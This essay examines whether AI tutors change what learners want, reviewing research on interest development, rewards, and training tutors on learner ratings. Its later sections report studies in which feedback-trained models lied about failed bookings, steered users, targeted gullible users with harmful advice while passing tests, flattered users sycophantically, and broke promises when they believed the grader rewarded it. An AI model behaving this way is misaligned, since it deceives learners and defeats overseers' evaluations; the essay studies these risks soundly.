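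Pettigrew thinks that people have some obligation to give weight to their other selves, unless those selves have values they find morally abhorrent. Otherwise they are largely free to set the weights, and may give less to a future self they hardly recognise themselves in. He also admits that many people have never set any weights, even for ordinary decisions such as how much to save for retirement. Ana has probably never considered how much weight to give the person she will be at twenty, so her tutor's developer would have to choose a number for her. If he gave changed Ana 59 percent of the weight before the lessons began, ten pushes would be worth 9.5 and the tutor would leave her alone. With 61 percent, they would be worth 10.5.

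## Whether AI tutors change what learners want

A developer who wonders how much weight to give a future Ana's wishes is assuming that the tutor could change what Ana wants. Researchers have studied whether tutors change what learners want much less than they have studied tutors' effects on test scores.

Interest is different from use, effort and achievement, though it is easy to confuse them. A study that measures one may provide little evidence about the others. Ana might spend an hour a week with the tutor because her teacher makes her, concentrate hard because there is an exam on Friday, and get a better mark because the explanations were clear. She could do all of this and like algebra no more than she did in September.

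### From a passing interest to a lasting one

Psychologists distinguish situational interest, a passing state that an activity sets off, from individual interest, which a person carries from one setting to another. The standard account of how the one grows into the other comes from Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, describe the phases in detail:

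1. *Triggered situational interest.* Something new, surprising or puzzling catches the learner's attention. The feeling need not be pleasant, and even confusion or shock can start it.
2. *Maintained situational interest.* The learner keeps meeting the subject and starts to see what it has to do with her own life. She needs tasks that are hard enough to be worth doing but that she can manage.
3. *Emerging individual interest.* She looks for more by herself, asks her own questions and gives up free time. A difficult stretch can still put her off.
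4. *Well-developed individual interest.* She keeps going through difficulties and often enjoys them. Her interest no longer depends on rewards or on other people's help, and it may shape her choice of career.

Ana seems to be entering the third phase when she covers the solution with her hand, because nobody asked her to. But this happened on only one evening, and the tutor had set the problem.

Yan and colleagues also describe how curiosity can develop into a lasting interest. A learner notices a gap in what she knows and enjoys filling it, which ends her curiosity about that gap. She develops a lasting interest only if this happens many times, so that she expects to enjoy the next question and knows enough to notice it. A tutor that answers every question well could therefore satisfy Ana's curiosity each time without helping her develop a lasting interest.

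The model is plausible, but evidence for it came slowly. *Interest development* (2017) reports that the model had "only limited empirical support" more than ten years after it appeared. That paper tested part of the model on 187 primary school science pupils and concluded that repeatedly arousing situational interest affects how individual interest grows. In a later paper on the model, Hidi and Renninger (2026) stress that interest can develop with support and normally fluctuates. A pupil whose interest dips in one questionnaire may therefore not have lost it.

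### Prizes and felt-tip pens

Rewards can get a bored pupil started, but they can also weaken an interest she already has. In a classic experiment published in 1973, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens, and promised some of them a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, when the pens were out again but no certificate was on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had never heard of the certificate. Children who had received it as a surprise drew as much as before.

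One explanation is that a child who draws for a prize comes to believe the prize was her reason for drawing. Another, from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is that a promised prize feels like an attempt to control her, whereas being told she has done well makes her feel competent. In 1999, they and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments and found that expected prizes tended to reduce people's interest, while praise tended to increase it, though less so in children. Critics led by Judy Cameron replied that rewards don't reduce interest in tasks that were already dull, and may even lead people to do more of them.

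If the critics are right, points and badges are fairly safe for Ana in September, since she has no interest in algebra to lose. The risk comes later, when she has begun to like algebra and still earns points for it. The findings on praise offer little support for a tutor that calls every line she types brilliant, because she can't learn from such praise whether she has done well.

The experiment also measured the right thing, which is what the children did in their own time once there was no certificate to win.

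### What earlier tutors tried

The designers of PAT, the algebra tutor in Pittsburgh, hoped that realistic problems and private mistakes would make pupils more motivated. In 1996, Diana Cordova and Lepper tested such ideas directly by putting arithmetic exercises into a computer game with a fantasy story. Some versions used details about the child, and some let her make small choices, such as her spaceship's name. Children enjoyed these versions more and learned more from them.

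A decade later, Ryan Baker and colleagues worried that some pupils were getting through tutoring software by clicking for hints until it gave them the answer. They added an animated dog called Scooter, which looked angry when a pupil did this and gave the pupil extra exercises on the material they had skipped. Pupils then did it less often. But a pupil may stop because they are tired of the dog, without wanting to learn the material any more than before.

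A more basic problem was that most pupils hardly used such software. *One Click Away* notes that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year, and that pupils use these programs more when schools set aside time and teachers build them into lessons. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes what researchers call the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use a tool as its makers direct.

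### Asking learners about their interest

*Who Benefits, and When?* (Lee, 2026) followed one class of 23 third-graders for a semester as they used a mathematics platform that chose problems to suit each child, gave immediate feedback and included games and quests. The children rated their interest in mathematics out of 5. The average rose from 3.38 at the start to 3.60 after a month, then fell to 3.46 at the end, about four months in. The rise in the first month was statistically significant, but the final average was not significantly higher than at the start.

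Lee also found no reliable gain at any point among the children with the least interest, the pupils like Ana whom a tutor most needs to reach. They may still have gained nearly as much as everyone else. Their estimated rise after a month was 0.19 points, compared with 0.24 in the middle of the class and 0.22 near the top, and a class of 23 is too small to show whether they gained less.

The study also had no comparison class, so the early rise in interest might have come from the platform, the teacher, or the novelty of doing something different. Without the platform, the children's interest might have fallen over the semester, in which case the platform helped even though interest ended where it began.

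Their test scores followed a different path. Out of 100, the average was 54 at the start, 57 after a month, 80 after two months and 73 at the end. So scores had barely moved when interest was at its highest, and they were still well up when interest had fallen back. (Third-graders learn mathematics in any case, so the platform may not deserve all the credit for the scores.)

It is hard to tell from Lee's interviews what a child has come to want. One boy, Jake, solved many problems to finish the quests, and liked mathematics because "it didn't feel like studying." He may have started to like mathematics or just the games, and we would have to take away the quests to find out. Rachael had gaps in her knowledge from changing schools. The platform gave her first-grade problems, she kept getting them right, and she came to feel confident in class. Her story is closer to the four-phase model's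 account of feeling competent, though her confidence doesn't show that she became interested in mathematics.

Another study tried to work on the second phase directly, by getting students to connect mathematics with their own lives. *Utilizing generative AI to promote high school students' personal relevance to math* was a quasi-experiment, meaning that students were not assigned to groups fully at random. It compared individual and collective use of a generative AI system among 218 Chinese high school students. Collective use strengthened students' sense that mathematics was connected with who they were, both immediately and a week later, although the researchers had expected individual use to work better because it was more personal. In interviews, students who had used the AI individually said that the links it drew to their ideal careers and life goals were too abstract, and they doubted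 that these would be of practical use.

The students in the collective version may have influenced one another, which would fit Fantuzzo's view that classmates can help or hinder someone who is trying to care about something new, though the groups may also have differed from the start. The result is weak evidence against the fear that a tutor gains power over a pupil simply by fitting its message to her. But a pupil can find a subject relevant without being interested in it, as Ana would if she accepted that vets need algebra and still found it tedious.

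The most direct test of whether an AI tutor changes learners' interest is a randomized trial in a university marketing course, reported in *Interact more, learn more?*. Some students had a generative AI tutor and others had ordinary teaching. The two groups did not differ significantly in their interest in the course, their confidence in their ability or their performance. Among the students with the tutor, those who used it more did no better on any of these measures. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports similar results from a semester-long trial with about 450 undergraduates, but the two papers may describe the same trial, so we shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

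A trial that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that there is none. If 450 students split evenly into two groups, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread around the average), but it would often miss a difference half that size. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a tutor made a tenth of the class keener on marketing and another tenth less keen, the average might not move. These tutors were also meant to teach marketing, so we can learn little from the result about a tutor designed to make students like it.

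### Having a tutor and using it

Other trials have measured how much students use a tutor. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two randomized trials in American school districts with 355 young pupils in total. All the pupils had access to an AI reading tutor and were meant to have time to use it. Some worked alone, while others met in small groups with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. These helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

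Of the pupils working alone, only 61 percent in one district and 53 percent in the other ever used the AI tutor. Counting those who never used it, these pupils averaged about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. The company behind the tutor says pupils typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Having a helper added about 1 minute a week in one district and 4 in the other, even though talking took up roughly half of each session. Pupils with helpers also read 71 and 80 percent more stories in the two districts, but there was no sign that their reading improved.

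These trials tested the helpers, since every group had the AI tutor. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson says the results don't necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work, because the pupils used it far less than they needed to. For the same reason, the trials can't show whether a child who used the tutor enough would come to like reading. We also can't conclude from the low use that the children disliked the tutor, because six-year-olds don't set their own timetables, and the helpers made a difference at some sites and hardly any at others.

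The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee avoids part of this problem because pupils could choose whether to ask the tutor for help. Their minutes of practice are weak evidence of what they wanted, since they had to attend the daily sessions. In the second year, 96 percent of pupils messaged the tutor at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days she practised and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

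Maths scores rose slightly, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The comparison classes had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software, so the trial can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of practising on Khan Academy. *One Click Away* suggests that most of the gain came from the practice. If so, achievement rose among pupils who mostly didn't want to talk to the tutor.

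In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. This may well help pupils who wouldn't have thought to ask, but an open chat window is no longer evidence that the pupil wanted it.

Barshay reports higher use of Goblins, a maths practice site that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona had in the 2025–26 school year. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, though only 6 percent used it for half an hour. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and the education researcher Jing Liu, who studied the site, says that this "made the students want to use it." Liu may be right, but teachers assigned the problems, so we can't tell how much pupils used the site by choice. And even pupils who wanted to talk to the cartoon may not have wanted to do more maths.

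### Taking part less

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. According to Barshay, the researchers randomly assigned 15 instructors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses, and the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered participation in the learning management system, the course's online platform, by 0.90 standard deviations and final grades by 0.37.

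These are large effects. If participation follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.90 would put a typical student with the assistant below about 82 percent of the students without it. But there were only thirty instructors, so chance differences between them could have made the effects look bigger or smaller than they are.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced existing learning activities. A student who gets a summary of the reading from the assistant has less reason to open the reading. The platform's records would look the same whether she had become less interested in biology or had only found a quicker way to finish the week's work.

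Other trials show that a chatbot needn't have this effect. Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Chat*, found that messages from a chatbot raised students' grades and their use of academic support such as tutoring. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations and didn't reduce the effort students put into reading. But the students had an incentive to do well in the exam, so their effort may show only that they wanted the reward.

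The clearest evidence that design matters comes from a Belgian trial reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 2,440 secondary students to learn about income tax in one of three ways. One group used ordinary course materials, another had shortened instruction and a generic chatbot that had general information about tax, and the third had a chatbot that had information about the Belgian tax code and adapted to each student's answers. Compared with the ordinary materials, the tailored chatbot raised the share of students who completed the module by 9.7 percentage points, while the generic one lowered it by 5.0. *The Tailoring Premium* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025), a later summary of the same trial, reports an effect of 13.2 points for the tailored chatbot, so the exact size is uncertain.

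Finishing a module on income tax is some sign of willingness, but a student might finish because the questions made sense, without caring about tax. The researchers planned to measure motivation, including interest in financial topics, but about three quarters of the students never gave complete answers to the final test. If the tailored chatbot kept some bored students going who would otherwise have dropped out, the average interest of its finishers would be lower, even though it had made nobody less interested.

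### Interest after the tutor has gone

None of these studies reports what learners wanted a year later, or what they chose to do in their own time once they no longer had the tutor. The Tennessee trial lasted long enough, but its results concern practice, messages and test scores. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's November 2026 review of AI in schools counted 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports that most of those earlier 20 looked at how well people did a task in the short term.

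Researchers have at least checked what happens to achievement when the AI is taken away. *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that students often produce stronger work with AI but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, without it. An interest that depended on quests or a talking cartoon might disappear in the same way. It might also last, so that a boy who learned to use shadows to get home for lunch still looks for the Little Bear a month later.

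We also can't learn much from these results about the changes that would worry Ana's parents. A questionnaire about interest in mathematics wouldn't show that a pupil had begun to crave praise or the tutor's company, and she would look like a success if we counted only her minutes of use.

One trial treats a learner's goal as the outcome. *Correcting Asymmetry of Information* (Polanco-Jimenez, 2026) is a registered study of how a chatbot's persona affects secondary students' intentions to go on to higher education, especially among students from migrant backgrounds. It extends a trial with 163 participants in Belgium to six European countries and adds a placebo group. A student who says after the conversation that she intends to go to university may have learned something about fees or entry requirements, or she may want something new. To tell which, the researchers would need to know what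 she believed about university beforehand and whether she still wants to go when the application is due.

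## What happens when a tutor is trained on learner feedback

Researchers know little about what pupils come to want after using an AI tutor, but developers can still train a tutor on learner feedback. Suppose Ana's tutor records her thumbs up and thumbs down, how long she uses it and how often she returns, and the developer retrains the tutor on this data every few weeks.

Training a tutor on learner feedback can go wrong in three ways, which we can call pandering, steering and attachment. In pandering, the tutor serves the wants Ana already has by giving her the answers she came for. In steering, it moves her towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Finding a problem to interest her takes skill, and the problem may still not interest her, whereas praising her is easy, so a tutor that gets her to care about praise will collect more thumbs up. In attachment, it makes her want the tutor itself,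 so that she opens it in the evening for company.

Pandering doesn't change what Ana wants, though it may stop her from outgrowing it. It is also the easiest of these habits for a tutor to learn in training, because she gives the thumbs up straight away. Steering is rewarded only later, once her wants have changed. Attachment is rewarded most directly through return visits, since a pupil who misses her tutor comes back whether or not she has homework. So a developer who counts only ratings will mostly reward pandering, and one who also counts visits will reward attachment too, even if nobody at the firm wants either.

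### The changed pupil gives the next score

A tutor that steers a pupil or makes her attached to it changes the person who will rate it next. Suppose a tutor gushes over everything its hundred pupils type. In September, 55 of them give it a thumbs up and the other 45 a thumbs down. A plainer version gets 50 thumbs up, so the developer keeps the one that gushes. Each term, a fifth of the pupils who dislike the gushing come to enjoy it. Nine have changed their minds by January and seven more by Easter, so approval rises from 55 percent to 64 and then 71. The developer's chart makes the tutor look better every term, although only the pupils have changed and the software is the same.

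Meanwhile, some pupils who would have liked the plainer version in September now find it cold. If the developer tests it again at Easter, it may lose badly. The developer then trains the next tutor on the Easter ratings, and that tutor gushes even more. (This is the situation that Carroll and colleagues model, in which an action today changes how a person scores the actions of tomorrow.)

The chart would look the same if the tutor had taught those sixteen pupils to love proofs, and it could look much the same if the tutor had changed nobody. If 20 of the 45 pupils who disliked the gushing stopped using the tutor, 55 of the remaining 80 would still like the gushing, and approval would be 69 percent. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to find the pupils who left and learn what those who stayed now like.

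### The feeling of learning

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) gives good reason to doubt that high ratings mean pupils are learning. The researchers taught the same physics in two ways to 149 Harvard students. In one room, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the sample problems while the students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the problems in small groups before seeing the same solutions. The two classes swapped methods for a second topic.

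Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student in an active class would outscore about 68 percent of those who heard the lecture, but would rate her learning lower than about 71 percent of them rated theirs.

In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 said the active classes were disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that they weren't learning. Deslauriers and colleagues warn that a superstar lecturer could make students feel they were learning so much that they would choose lectures over a method that teaches them more. A language model can keep producing smooth explanations, so a tutor trained on ratings could easily have the same effect.

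Students can learn to interpret effort differently. In a later physics course, the instructor began the semester with a 20-minute talk about these findings, and 75 percent of the students said afterwards that it had helped them feel more favourable towards active learning. There was no comparison class, so some might have become more favourable anyway. But the talk is a decent example of changing what students want by giving them reasons.

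Higher ratings don't always mean less learning, either. In a similar trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024), 146 medical students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after active sessions than after passive ones, and rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. They had a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer, and they had worked in teams the year before, so the active sessions may have felt less difficult. Because ratings can rise or fall when students learn more, a developer can't correct them simply by reversing them.

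How the teacher runs the class also seems to matter. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. Students in the active classes were also slightly less likely to call the material useful or important, so a method can teach students a subject while making it less appealing to them.

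Universities have collected student ratings of their teachers for decades, and researchers have pooled many studies that compare these ratings with what students learned. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. An earlier review, *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, found a small relationship on average. Even if the earlier review is right, a developer who picked the best-rated of several tutors would have little reason to expect it to teach the most.

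The closest evidence for AI tutors comes from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 student code submissions and the AI tutor's feedback on them. Students rated about 38 percent of the messages. They were more likely to rate a message helpful if they went on to act on it, and if it offered guidance on what to do. Other things being equal, a message that identified a mistake had about 40 percent lower odds of a helpful rating.

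The result about mistakes is shaky, because nearly all the messages identified one and the effect was barely statistically significant. The more striking result is how little these features helped predict the ratings. The full model's measure of fit was 0.0064, where 0 would mean they didn't help at all. A developer who trained a tutor on these ratings would mostly be optimizing for factors that nobody had recorded, such as how hard the student had found the problem.

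The wording of the scale may have added to the problem. The top rating meant that the message was helpful and that the student had fixed everything, so it partly measured whether the code now worked. In the later of the two semesters, students correctly applied 79 percent of the advice they acted on when a message gave away the answer, and 53 percent when it didn't. Niousha and colleagues think the students who were given answers were copying them, as Ana would. The ratings didn't clearly favour messages that gave away answers, and Niousha and colleagues don't claim that perceived helpfulness reflects learning.

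### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what training on user feedback can do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played users, talked with it, and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings in repeated rounds, with new conversations each time, until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

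Some of this behaviour was pandering. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated supportive replies more highly. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. These conversations ended after a single reply, so the training could reward the chatbot only for satisfying wants that users already had.

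Two settings with longer conversations came closer to steering. In one, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant often learned to lie that it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the user stops wanting the ticket, the assistant can still get a good rating without booking it.

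In the other setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. Both results also show steering only over a very short timescale, on a single decision, whereas Ana's parents would worry about a taste that lasts for years. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

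The most worrying result came when Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could pick them out even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A parent who tried a tutor like this for an evening would probably see nothing wrong.

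Standard tests might not catch it either. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as before the training on published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them).

The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, in some runs as much as three quarters of the data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's test scores, which could leave a developer feeling safer than before. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and instead did more to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

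When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies. But it should worry anyone who hopes to defend a tutor on paternalist grounds, because training on ratings can apparently produce both the behavior that gets high ratings and a paternalist excuse for it.

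Language models played all of these users, and none played a pupil. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem would arise even if only a few real people gave such feedback. That seems plausible for a tutor, since many fourteen-year-olds would reward one that did their homework. It is less clear how many would reward one that talked them out of a subject.

### A withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

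OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. This is good evidence of pandering in a real product. But the update also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

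The update got through testing even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them checked specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it, judging partly by their thumbs up and thumbs down. If a developer trains a tutor on pupils' approval and then uses the same measure to check the result, a tutor that panders will pass.

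### What people rate highly

Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that might have moderately or severely distorted their beliefs, value judgments or actions. This held for each of the three kinds of distortion.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, the share of thumbs up was well below average, and they had often expressed regret. But when they had come to believe something false, the share was above average. People can't regret a mistake they haven't noticed, so Ana would be slow to mark down a tutor that had persuaded her she was brilliant.

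We can't tell from these figures whether training on the ratings would make a model worse. People rated whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues don't know how they would have rated a better reply at the same point. They also tested a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer and can be used as the reward in training. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that disempower the user. The standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. A broader reward may therefore avoid the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without doing much to correct it.

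The same study has the best description of attachment. Some users treated the assistant as a boyfriend, a wife or a therapist, kept files to preserve its identity from one conversation to the next, and were distressed by limits on how many messages they could send. Most were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented. But some may have come looking for a partner, and Sharma and colleagues didn't trace the attachment to training on feedback. We can still only infer that training a tutor on return visits would make pupils attached to it, but the inference is fairly strong, because rewarding visits rewards whatever brings pupils back.

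### Giving way to a pupil

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether AI tutors pander to pupils. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, consists of short scripted conversations in six subjects. A pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the pupil then presses the tutor to agree. She may misuse advanced terms, say that her notes prove her right, or beg the tutor not to tell her she is wrong. The tutor fails if its next reply endorses or substantially blurs the misconception, but not merely for being tactful.

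The test covered two general-purpose models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each gave way about 14 percent of the time, but to different kinds of pressure:

| Model | Advanced terms | Notes or a teacher | Plea not to be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 15.3% | 8.9% |

The true rates may be higher. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them, and GPT-5.2 never failed one of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that the tutor had given way in 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and decided that 10 should have failed. If a tenth of all the passed replies should have failed, the overall rate would be about 23 percent.

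This panders to one particular want, the want to have been right. But the pupils were scripts, and Kasneci and Kasneci didn't measure whether anyone learned less. We also can't tell from their test why the models gave way. Training on people's preferences is a likely cause, but a model could also have learned to do this from the human conversations in its training data, where people often give way to each other.

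### Learning what the grader likes

So far, training has taught models that certain replies score well. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such a model would be hard to spot, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor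 not to use a tool they needed to finish it.

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, calls the resulting measure the grader gap. For this task, it is the rate of broken promises when the model has been taught that the grader rewards finishing, minus the rate when it has been taught that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. Late in training they were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points.

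The rise was stronger on some tasks than on others, and these versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released. None of them was a tutor, and no learner had rated them. The result still matters for tutors because a developer might rely on tests to catch pandering. A tutor with a large grader gap could correct Ana's mistakes whenever it detected a test that rewarded honesty, but tell her she was right in an ordinary session where only her rating was at stake, much as Brad, in Callard's music class, would do whatever the grade required and skip the concert.

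### What a thumbs down is good for

Developers still need feedback from pupils. Ana knows better than anyone when she can't follow an explanation, when she is bored, and when the tutor has talked down to her. A maths teacher reading the transcript could miss this, because the teacher is an adult who already understands the maths. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

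Deslauriers and colleagues, whose students rated the better teaching lower, still recommend asking students for frequent feedback, for example in papers that take a minute to write. Their interviews show why, since 10 of the 17 students worried that nobody would correct the errors they made during the active classes. An instructor can address that worry without going back to lecturing, but if he had seen only the ratings, he might have concluded that he should lecture.

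Complaints can also reveal a problem in teaching that otherwise works. If a student had told Yacek's physics teacher that she dreaded his muttered insults, he could have dropped them and kept the elevator lesson.

The effect of a complaint also depends on what the developer does with it. Suppose Ana gives a thumbs down to an explanation of negative numbers. An employee who reads the exchange and sees that the explanation was muddled can rewrite it. But if the thumbs down is used directly in the next round of training, the tutor may learn to stop bringing up negative numbers.

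## Other things a tutor could be trained and tested on

Rewarding what pupils learn is the obvious alternative to rewarding what they approve of. A tutor would gain nothing by avoiding negative numbers if its reward depended on whether Ana could subtract a negative number afterwards. A developer could also limit how far the tutor may change what pupils want, or let pupils, parents and teachers choose the tutor's aims. Whatever the training rewards, somebody can check later what the pupils have come to want.

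### Rewarding what pupils learn

The best field evidence comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which had instructions to hold back answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty for the other half.

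The algorithm keeps a set of guesses about where a student started, how fast she learns and how good she will get. After each problem, a language model counts her serious attempts, ignoring those that only fix a typo. The algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that fit this count. It then simulates the next ten problems many times and picks the difficulty with the highest expected reward.

The algorithm earned a full point for a problem at the level the researchers thought right for the student's current skill, and lost a quarter of a point for each level it was off. This reward didn't measure learning, which Chung and colleagues tested separately with a written exam that students took without devices.

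Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. This result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, leaving out 94 who dropped out or missed the exam, 29 whom staff had flagged for cheating, and 154 seniors whose course started a month before the algorithm worked. With the seniors included, the gain was a little under 0.12 and no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Beginners gained about 0.22 and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, though this difference could be due to chance. The paper equates 0.15 with six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate."

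The two groups finished about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent about an hour on each module, twice as long as the others. They also asked the chatbot for explanations more often and bare answers less often, according to a language model that graded the conversations. A teacher would be delighted to see this in Ana, but the students may have wanted the same things as before and had better problems, since an explanation is more useful on a problem of the right difficulty. They were also volunteers working towards a certificate that counted for college applications. Chung and colleagues asked about motivation only near the start, so we can't tell whether anybody came to like programming.

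The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's manner. Some students had a "learning buddy," while others had a tutor that drilled them or one that encouraged them to work things out for themselves. They found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement. The estimates are noisy, but they don't support the claim that a tutor must act like a friend to teach well.

### Practising on simulated pupils

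A five-month course gives a developer one exam score per student, which is very little to train a language model on. Most attempts to reward learning therefore use simulated pupils. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had one small language model tutor another on 10,000 maths problems. They scored each conversation as

r = s − λ(1 − p)

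where s is the share of the simulated pupil's final answers that were right, and p is 1 if every judge (also a language model) accepted the teaching and 0 otherwise. λ is the penalty for bad teaching, and the developer chooses it. On problems the tutor hadn't trained on, the results were as follows:

| Tutor | Rise in the pupil's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
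| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With a low penalty, the tutor might leave the pupil only a trivial last step, such as "2+3=?" The penalty clearly works, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't try the tutor on real students, and they say that only a later test of whether students can use what they learned would show real learning.

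Other researchers have tried to improve the reward or the simulated pupil. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to favour replies that met a teaching rubric and made the pupil's next answer more likely to be correct. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* trains the tutor to plan a whole conversation so that the pupil can solve the problem independently. *StudentSim* (2026) trains the simulated pupil as well as the tutor. In a small demonstration with chess, the tutor's reward depended on the move this pupil chose after reading its advice. The resulting tutor got better ratings than one trained with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, as the pupil.

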